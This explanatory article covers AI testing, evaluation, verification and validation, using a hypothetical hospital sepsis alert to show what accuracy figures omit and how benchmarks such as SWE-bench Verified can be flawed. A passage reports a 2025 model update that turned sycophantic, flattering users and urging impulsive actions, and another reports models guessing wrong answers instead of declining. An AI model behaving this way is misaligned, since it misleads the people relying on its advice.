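# Test, evaluation, verification and validation of AI: the evidence behind performance claims

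## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation each mean

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produces evidence about whether a system does what someone claims it does. Engineers were doing it long before modern AI. Claims about AI systems are usually about performance and tend to be a single figure, such as "this model is 96% accurate."

A claim that a model is 96% accurate naturally suggests that someone ran it on many cases with known answers and it got 96 in every 100 right. Such a run is evidence for something, but the claim leaves out so much that it is hard to say what the run supports or what result would have refuted the claim.

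Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying an alert model that reads patients' electronic records through the day and warns a nurse when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The seller's brochure has the 96% figure on the front page. Before anyone at the hospital can check that figure, they need to know whether it describes the model alone or the model with the hospital's data feed and alert screen attached. They need to know the task, since spotting sepsis that doctors have already begun to treat is much easier than warning of it hours ahead. They also need to know which patients the figure covers, because a result from adults on general wards may not apply to newborns. They need to know the test conditions, because somebody may have tidied the seller's archived records, while live records have gaps and late lab results. Finally, someone has to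 set the threshold for how good is good enough, because 96% might be excellent for one use and far too low for another.

With the blanks filled in, the claim might be that this alert system, running on this hospital's live records, warns of sepsis in adult ward patients several hours ahead, often enough and with few enough false alarms to be worth a nurse's attention. This wording is clumsier than the brochure's, but a hospital could test the claim and, if it is false, find out how.

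### Four terms, two goals and a method

People use the four words interchangeably, and different fields have used them in conflicting ways. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides usable definitions, though NIST still listed it as a draft in July 2026. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, and based its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers checking products against requirements.

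| Term | What it is | With the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any documented determination, in numbers or in words, of how far something meets set criteria | The hospital compares rival products against a written list of needs |
| Verification | An evaluation that asks whether the product meets its specification | The seller checks that each alert reaches the screen within the agreed delay |
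| Validation | An evaluation that asks whether the product meets the needs of its intended use | The hospital checks whether the alerts help its own nurses catch sepsis sooner |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring a defined characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure | An engineer scores the model on a fixed set of past records |

Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. It can include a survey or an expert review as well as a score, but it requires written criteria and a written method, so a demonstration that merely impresses its audience does not qualify. Verification and validation are both evaluations, but they have different purposes. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) distinguishes them with two questions, "Did you build the system correctly?" for verification and "Is it the right solution to the problem?" for validation.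 The software engineer Barry Boehm made much the same distinction in 1984, and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his wording: building the product right (verification) and building the right product (validation).

Testing is a method that can serve either verification or validation. If the contract requires a certain score on exactly the past records the engineer used, the run verifies that clause. Whether it also helps to validate the alert depends on how closely those records resemble the patients now on the wards, which the score doesn't measure. An evaluation can be useful without being a test. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can break into small measurable pieces and test automatically, or leave whole and ask about in a survey. An evaluator can also combine methods, for example by interviewing users to learn what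 they need and then benchmarking the product against those needs.

Verification requires a product and its specification, so an engineer can do it without ever visiting the hospital. Validation also requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's own requirements, which NIST describes as "insight into the user of a system". For AI, this knowledge is usually scattered. NIST points out that a developer knows the model deeply but probably not how resellers, service providers and end users will employ it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. In the sepsis case, the seller may not know that one nurse covers the whole ward at night, and the ward may not know which patients the training data left out. A seller can therefore deliver a finished verification but hardly a finished validation, and a buyer who reads "clinically validated"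 on a brochure should ask in which clinic the system was validated.

### Hard cases

A product can meet its specification and still be no good, because the specification was wrong. Something close to this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI agents real programming problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct when it passes the associated automated tests, which act as the specification. The research group METR studied whether the people who run such projects would accept the passing solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even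 after an adjustment for the noise in maintainers' own decisions.

Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote those changes, so the figure describes an older generation of systems. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, and METR does not interpret the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities. The result does show a gap between the two goals, since the changes passed verification against the tests but failed validation against what the maintainers needed.

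A faulty specification can also cause a good program to fail verification. The tests in such projects are often written to confirm one particular fix, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how this can make them too strict. They then reject a program that solves the problem another way, even though a user would have been happy with it.

A product can also please its users while breaking its specification. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem was missed. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, where a small share of users tried the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported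 that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the other signals were positive. It began to roll the update back within days. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had not verified that the update met this requirement, because none of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

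The favourable A/B tests are weak evidence that the update passed validation. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests also counted those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The tests therefore partly measured what the update had been trained to increase. Approval in a short trial is also a poor measure of whether a product meets the needs of its intended use. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and someone who asks whether to quit a job needs more than an enjoyable answer.

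### Model and system

The last hard case is a secure model inside an insecure product. In NIST's example of a badly framed objective, an organisation sets out to assess the security of its system but examines only the model, so its finding leaves out the infrastructure around it. The hospital's alert model might resist every attempt to fool it with doctored inputs while the server that stores its records still has the factory password. A finding that the model is secure would be true, but it would miss the weakness an attacker would be more likely to use.

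The model is the trained component, and the system is the whole product, including its data feeds, safeguards, interface and users. "This model is 96% accurate" describes only the component, but a hospital buys the system. Whether a patient is treated also depends on the feed that supplies the lab results, the cut-off above which the software raises an alert, the screen, and a nurse who may have silenced several earlier alerts.

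Engineers normally check each part of a complicated product and then check how the parts fit together. NIST warns that this works less well for AI, because a model can behave unpredictably and it is hard to predict how it will affect everything built on top of it. Human operators make assessment harder still. The Department of Defense strategy quotes a National Research Council report on aviation, which explains that twentieth-century assessors could approve the aircraft and the crew separately because the intelligence lay almost entirely with the crew. Once the machine and the crew share that intelligence, someone has to assess them together.

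NIST (2025) studied whole applications in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). It defined their context broadly to include users, goals, tasks and resources, as well as the technical, social and organisational surroundings. ARIA's terminology is still slightly inconsistent, because "model testing" there means sending a fixed list of prompts to a complete application.

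### Words with a second meaning

Reliability can describe a measurement or a system. A measurement is reliable when repeating it gives the same result, as when two doctors read the same chart and agree on whether the patient had sepsis. A system is reliable when it performs consistently over time and over repeated runs, as when the alert works as well in November as it did in March. Either can be reliable without the other. If the doctors keep disagreeing, the alert's score will vary from one test to the next even though the software hasn't changed. A reliable measurement can also show that a system performs erratically.

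Making a measurement more reliable can make it less valid. NIST notes that a simpler concept is easier to measure consistently, but measuring it reveals less about the target. If the hospital replaced "had sepsis" with "received antibiotics", any two clerks would agree on the answer, but they would no longer be measuring sepsis. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

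"Validation" has a separate meaning in machine learning. A validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to choose between versions of a model. A good score on it does not validate the model in the sense of the table above, because it involves neither users nor a hospital. "Test data" also has a separate meaning, usually any inputs the model did not train on. NIST regards that overlap as harmless so long as readers can tell the uses apart.

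Older documents may use these terms differently. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983) defines validation as the correctness of the final program with respect to the software requirements, which is close to what NIST, the bureau's successor, now calls verification. The guideline uses verification to mean checking each stage of the work for internal consistency and completeness. A report from the 1980s that a program "was validated" may therefore mean only that the program matched its specification.

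### Fingerprints and weapons

NIST traces its part in this history to the late 1960s and automated fingerprint identification, on a web page now titled *SI measurement and evaluation*. (The agency began replacing "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", after an executive order of September 2026.) Banner's *The State of Development of the FBI's Automatic Fingerprint Identification System* reports that the FBI received 20,000 to 30,000 fingerprint inquiries a day, which a staff of over 3,000 searched by hand against the cards of about 20 million people. The FBI decided in 1965 to automate the work and brought in the National Bureau of Standards.

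An early trial there shows that a test can come well before a claim. Wegstein (1969), in *A Semi-automated Single Fingerprint Identification System*, had one person code fourteen fingerprints by hand for a computer file. A second person coded fourteen other impressions of the same fingers, taken between five months and eight years later. The computer scored every pair for similarity. When a score of 14 or more counted as a match, thirteen of the later prints matched only the earlier print of the same finger, and the other matched both the correct print and one from a different finger. Results were much worse for nine prints of the plain arch type.

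That is a respectable result, but Wegstein followed it with a list of what he still did not know. He asked what threshold score the system should use, how probable it was that an identification was correct, whether police technicians could learn to code prints consistently, and whether a computer would search the file fast enough. He ended with "Finally, will the system be useful?" The list covers most of what was missing from the performance claim, and validation has to answer the last question. When a prototype fingerprint reader was ready in August 1972, it went to the FBI's Identification Division for testing among the people who would have to work with it. According to Wing's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, the institute also supplied public datasets and test procedures in later decades for judging other people's fingerprint and biometric systems.

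The acronym TEVV has strong military roots. In 2014 a US defence working group on the "test and evaluation, verification and validation" of autonomous systems became fully functional. It took its definitions of verification and validation from the systems engineering chapter of the Pentagon's acquisition guidebook. According to the Department of Defense, TEVV results make up the body of evidence that goes before a certification board and ultimately before the milestone decision authority, the official who determines whether the level of safety, performance and risk is acceptable. The results do not themselves certify a weapon or give anyone authority to operate it.

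### Why most findings are probabilities

The same working group had to accept that nobody can test an autonomous system in every situation it might meet. Even a system as simple as a hospital alert has too many possible inputs to test them all. A record with just 100 yes-or-no entries can take 2<sup>100</sup> different forms, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and real records hold far more entries.

Formal verification is a way round this for some software. An engineer writes the specification in a mathematical language, then either proves that the program satisfies it or has a computer search all possible executions for a violation. NIST judges that for large AI models this "is not generally achievable". One reason is the size of the models, and another is the difficulty of understanding why they produce a given output. A third is that nobody can specify mathematically exactly which records belong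 to patients who are about to develop sepsis. If somebody could, the hospital would have little need for a model that learns from examples. It may still be possible to prove narrower properties, especially of the conventional software around the model. The defence group suggested building on that by having a simple, checkable monitor watch the complicated component and take over when it goes outside set limits.

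Being unable to test AI exhaustively may be less of a loss than it sounds because, as the Department of Defense points out, ordinary safety-critical software was not tested exhaustively either. Confidence in that software came from quality steps, checklists and established practice. Confidence in AI depends more on a sample of test cases, and the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the consequences of black-box AI components. An evaluator can only estimate how likely the system is to perform well in untested cases, and the estimate is only as good as the match between those cases and the tested ones. According to NIST, the estimate can also become outdated, because the conditions the system works in change and some systems go on learning after testing.

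## What an accuracy figure leaves out

All the hospital has so far is the brochure's 96%. To get from "accurate on this test" to "performs well in use", a buyer has to accept seven premises:

1. The test items measure the task that the claim is about.
2. The model had not seen the items in training, and their labels are correct.
3. The score exceeds what chance variation could produce.
4. All errors cost the same.
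5. The average holds for every group of people.
6. Conditions in use stay as they were in the test.
7. No other property of the system matters.

If any of these premises is false, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the accuracy figure is correct. This section covers premises 3 and 4 first because a buyer can largely test them with arithmetic.

### The numbers behind the 96%

Suppose the seller tested the alert on the records of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis. The alert flagged 500 patients, and 140 of them developed sepsis.

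| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model was right about 140 + 9,440 patients, so its accuracy is 95.8%, which the brochure rounds up. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who were true cases, is 140 out of 500, or 28%. Only a little more than one in four alerts is therefore for a patient developing sepsis, and 60 patients with sepsis get no alert.

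A program that never raises an alert would be right about all 9,800 patients without sepsis and wrong about the 200 who have it. Its accuracy would be 98%, more than two points higher than the product's, even though it would be useless for detecting sepsis.

This happens because sepsis is rare in these records. The model's false-positive rate, the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, is only 3.7%, but there are 49 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. If 10% of the patients had sepsis and the model kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, its positive predictive value would rise to 68%, but its accuracy would fall to 93.7%.

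### What an error costs

Accuracy gives a missed case of sepsis the same weight as a false alarm that sends a nurse down the ward unnecessarily. By that measure, the silent program, with 200 errors, does better than the alert, with 420.

Suppose instead that a missed case is as bad as C false alarms. The alert's errors are then equivalent to 60C + 360 false alarms and the silent program's to 200C, so the alert is better when C is above about 2.6. A program that flagged everybody would miss nobody but raise 9,800 false alarms, and the alert is better than that program until C reaches about 157. Most people would put C for a life-threatening condition somewhere between those limits, but the hospital has to choose the value because no test result can supply it. Even a single value of C is a simplification, because the tenth false alarm of a night probably does more damage than the first if the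 nurse has begun to ignore the screen.

The seller also chose how many patients to flag. A model of this kind normally gives each patient a risk score, and somebody sets the threshold above which the software raises an alert. The same model might produce any of these results:

| Threshold | Flagged | Cases found | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 98.2% |
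| As in the brochure | 500 | 140 | 70% | 28% | 95.8% |
| Low | 1,200 | 170 | 85% | 14% | 89.4% |

Accuracy is highest in the row where the alert misses 140 of the 200 cases, so a seller who tuned the product for accuracy would choose that threshold. Moving from the brochure's threshold to the low one finds 30 more patients but also raises 670 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra patient. The change is worthwhile only if a missed case is worse than 22 false alarms.

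If the risk scores are calibrated, the hospital can calculate the threshold directly. Calibrated scores match how often sepsis occurs, so about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk develop it. The hospital should then raise an alert whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + C). If C is 20, the threshold is about 5%. If C is 1, which is the assumption built into accuracy, the threshold is 50%, and few patients on an ordinary ward would reach it.

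The rule fails when the scores are badly calibrated. If the screen showed an average risk of 80% for the 500 flagged patients, it would overstate their risk almost threefold, since only 28% of them had sepsis. The accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value wouldn't reveal this. Good calibration isn't enough, though, because a program that gave every patient a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated on these records but wouldn't help a nurse decide whom to visit.

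### What a model does when it does not know

The sepsis alert must classify every patient, but a language model can also decline to answer. Accuracy gives no credit for declining, so guessing when uncertain never lowers a model's score compared with declining, and sometimes raises it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tries to measure guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Alongside accuracy, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The firm treats this as a rate of guessing, which is not quite right, since a model may also assign a high probability to a wrong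 answer. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise a refusal.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, four percentage points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrong answers fell by much more, from about 38 in every hundred questions to about 19, mainly because Astra guessed less. Sol had guessed at 92% of the questions it did not get right, while Astra guessed at 51% and left the rest unanswered.

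Accuracy can also make two models look further apart than they are. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model at 50% accuracy, 13 points behind Astra, with a guessing rate of 15%. In a hundred questions, Argon would give about 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones, against 63 and 19 for Astra. Their net scores were almost identical, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. The better choice again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Astra is ahead if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good, and Argon overtakes it once the harm is slightly greater. Astra is therefore the obvious choice for a pub quiz, but probably not for looking up a drug dose.

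The firm removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark in October, so later figures aren't comparable with those from September. For the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Argon, 11% for its more accurate sibling Carbon, and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all the models tested and a guessing rate of 59%.

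A guessing rate can also mislead, because it covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which means it gives about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and has a guessing rate of nearly 60%. Fable guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly, but those are only 21 in every hundred. Carbon, with 58% accuracy, gives only 4 or 5 wrong answers per hundred. A buyer needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, because no single percentage gives all three.

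### How much of a score is luck

Premise 3 is about chance. Suppose a language model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions. With 500 different questions of the same kind, it would have scored a little higher or lower. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many questions.

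For the sepsis alert, the same formula gives an accuracy of 95.8%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. But only 200 of the patients had sepsis, so the 70% sensitivity has a wider margin of plus or minus 6.4 points, and the true figure could easily be 65% or 75%. A large test set can contain little evidence about the rare cases the hospital wants the product to detect.

The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each model takes a separate test of 500 questions and scores around 80%, their scores have to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A seller's claim of 83% against a rival's 80% is therefore weak evidence that the seller's model is better.

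It is better to give both models the same questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons, with a confidence interval on the difference, because they cancel the noise that the two models share, such as a set of questions that happens to be hard. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. Suppose there are 35 of these among the 500 questions, and the better model gets 25 of them right. The difference is 3 points, plus or minus 2.3, so the interval excludes zero. Pairing helps less when the models are less alike. If there were 135 such questions, split 75 to 60, the difference would still be 3 points, but the interval would be plus or minus 4.5, and pairing would barely narrow it.

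Language models add another source of chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to decide how many runs are enough. The evaluator runs the model ten times on each of 100 random questions, then calculates the average variance within questions and the variance between the questions' average scores. Further runs are no longer worthwhile once the variance within questions, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variance between them.

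For the model that scored 80%, suppose the variance is 0.04 within questions and 0.12 between them. Running the test ten times reduces the within-question variance to 0.004, but the interval shrinks only from 3.5 points to 3.1, because most of the variance is between questions and the test still has only 500 of them.

Whether those 3.1 points matter depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. In the example above, ten runs would estimate benchmark accuracy to within little more than half a point, but generalized accuracy only to within 3.1 points. According to NIST's *New Report*, the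 agency's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A league table can therefore rank two models correctly on the test and still be poor evidence of which will do better on anything else. The hospital needs the generalized figure because its patients were not in the seller's file.

The NIST team also tested the generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Roughly, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and uses the two to predict the chance of a right answer. The team applied it to 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. It gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions about the data, but offers some ways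 to check them. Every method still assumes that the questions represent the wider universe of questions, though benchmark writers don't usually draw them at random.

The method can also show differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one asking questions about small tables and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given question about tables, but their performance varied more from one question to another than it did on the arguments. A user of the first kind of system might learn which questions to avoid, while a user of the second can't rely on getting the same answer when they repeat a question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels the question writers had assigned, so either different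 questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were wrong.

Reporting practice is less advanced than this. NIST's companion draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. According to Executive Gov, it recommends that evaluators take the much more basic step of reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores.

### Whether a better score carries over

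The discussion so far has covered only new cases of the same kind as the old ones. Premise 6 covers performance on different kinds of data, but that performance also bears on the best defence of accuracy, which is that accuracy usually picks the right model despite its faults.

In an influential paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues pointed out that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, with nothing in the procedure to choose between them. They called this underspecification. The team trained models repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects details such as a model's starting values. The models did equally well on the ordinary test but differed on harder ones, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from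 a type of camera absent from the training data. If two versions of the sepsis alert both score 95.8%, the hospital can't tell from the score which of them will work well with its own equipment.

A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported a much more encouraging result in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored each one on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way. When they plotted the two scores against each other, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, scores on data like the training data accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores on one newly collected set, after a rescaling that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. The figure was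 98.4% for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

The line generally ran below the diagonal, so models did worse on the new data, but their ranking stayed the same. A simple mathematical case in the paper shows how this can happen. Two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them slightly in a random direction, which has very little effect when each point has many dimensions. Every linear classifier's rescaled accuracy is then multiplied by roughly α/γ. If that ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5% and one with 90% drops to about 81.5%.

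This suggests that a buyer comparing five products can use their scores on one decent shared test to draw up a shortlist, even if the test data don't quite match the buyer's own. But it doesn't justify quoting those scores as forecasts of accuracy on the buyer's data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including one that closely resembles the hospital's situation. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images, models must detect tumours in images from a hospital that was absent from the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds can't fully explain it. They trace the shift mostly to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. A sepsis alert uses records instead of images,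 but hospitals also differ in how they keep records.

Later work found that the line can even slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied training data with two common defects, wrong labels and a misleading clue, such as a colour that partly gave away which handwritten digit was in the picture. Scores on old and new data still rose together when few labels were wrong, but with enough wrong labels, the models that did better on the old data did worse on the new. This reversal depended on models fitting the faulty training labels completely, and in an experiment with satellite images, stopping training early removed it. Sepsis records could well have both defects, since doctors disagree about who had sepsis and a record may contain clues, such as an order for a blood test, that reflect a doctor's suspicion as much as the patient's illness.

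Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the remedies for misleading clues that did best on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise choosing a remedy using the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand. For a hospital, that would mean one with data as close as possible to its own.

A perfectly straight line would show that the ranking by accuracy holds at a new hospital. If sepsis were also rare there, the program that never raises an alert would still rank above the product, so the line would not support the brochure's claim.

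## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

A narrow confidence interval is no help if the test contains the wrong questions, the model was trained on them, or the answer key is wrong. Premises 1 and 2 rule out these faults, but checking those premises requires someone to read the questions, not just do arithmetic.

### From the ability to the score

No instrument directly measures "mathematical reasoning" or "coding ability". Psychologists had the same problem with personality, and in the 1950s they developed the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the abstract quality, or construct, that it is supposed to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of someone claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. A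 model can be accurate without reasoning well, since it may get a problem right because it has seen the answer.

Benchmark designers make several choices in turning an ability into a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these choices with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. Its makers first had to define the ability they wanted to measure. They described problems that need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing informal reasoning, and they noted that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logic. This definition is clearer than most, but a low score could still mean poor reading or poor logic, and the total doesn't show which.

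A benchmark's items are a sample of all the problems its makers could have written. These samples are often unrepresentative because the makers used whatever questions were easily available. The AIME, an American maths competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on AIME questions would not predict how well a model copes with larger numbers.

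The scoring rule can also make a benchmark test skills it was not meant to measure. Under exact matching, an answer counts only if it is identical to the one in the key, so a model that reasons correctly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues would go further and let every model submit an expression for the scoring software to calculate.

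Finally, a benchmark's validity depends on the conclusion people draw from its scores. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths questions, and doubt its validity only when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

The seller of the sepsis alert had to make the same choices. Suppose the seller counted an alert as correct if it appeared at any point in the stay of a patient who developed sepsis. If 50 of the 140 correct alerts came after a doctor had started treatment, the alert gave useful warning in only 90 of the 200 cases. Its sensitivity for the hospital's purpose would be 45%, even though the brochure's 70% was calculated correctly.

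Evaluators can also check whether a benchmark measures the ability it names by comparing it with other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria for this. Scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest mathematical version, a model's score on a benchmark is λθ + ε, where θ is the model's hidden ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε is error. Two maths benchmarks correlate because they share θ. If both correlate as strongly with a history quiz as they do with each other, θ is probably something broader than maths.

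### What 445 benchmarks did

Bean and colleagues studied how much care benchmark makers take to ensure that their benchmarks measure the abilities they name. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and cut them to 2,189 with a keyword search. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. Human reviewers selected 445 of these.

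Twenty-nine experts coded these papers with a fixed list of questions about how each benchmark's concept was defined, its items chosen, its answers scored and its claims supported. The team had 46 of the papers coded twice. Agreement between the two codings averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random answers. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two codings matched about three times in four, so the review's percentages are approximate.

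About 78% of the papers defined the concept they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of their items from such data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

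A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. They are better evidence about the field's habits than about any particular benchmark. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

The team makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the concept they are measuring, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should be open about the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, and compare models statistically. They should also analyse the errors that models make and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. The error analysis is probably the most useful to a buyer because it can show, for example, that most failures are formatting mistakes and the benchmark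 is therefore largely a test of formatting.

### Seen questions and wrong answers

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test items or something very close to them. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on vast amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public. If 20% of the items were in a model's training data and it gets all of those right, but only 70% of the others, it scores 76%. Six of those points came from exposure, but the score alone doesn't show this. A hospital can have the same problem if a patient was admitted twice and the model's seller used one stay for training and the other for testing.

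Researchers can check a benchmark for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether scores fall. When this was done for GSM8K, scores fell significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. To prevent contamination, benchmark makers can keep some items private or add a "canary string", a distinctive run of characters that helps developers find the file and remove it from their training data. NIST's testing programme, AITE, keeps the test data hidden from the models in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

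Label errors are mistakes in the answer key, and they distort results most when the cases of interest are rare. Suppose the clerks who labelled the sepsis records had wrongly marked 1% of the 9,800 patients without sepsis as having it, adding 98 false cases to the 200 real ones. The alert would flag about 4 of the 98 as well as 140 of the real cases, so its measured sensitivity would fall from 70% to 48% (144 of 298). Its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

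A faulty answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that was confident in a correct answer was penalized for its confidence whenever the key was wrong. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks without the known grading errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

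### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose passing solutions maintainers often would not have accepted, suffered from both contamination and faulty scoring. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with problems from 12 Python projects. The model receives a bug report or similar issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check that its change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. The sample was lopsided from the start, with 850 of the 2,294 problems coming from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

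Many of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began routinely reporting scores on it when they launched new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

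The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. In one case, the description mentioned one bug and the tests covered three.

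The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, since the audit didn't cover the rest. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, no model could score above about 84% on skill alone.

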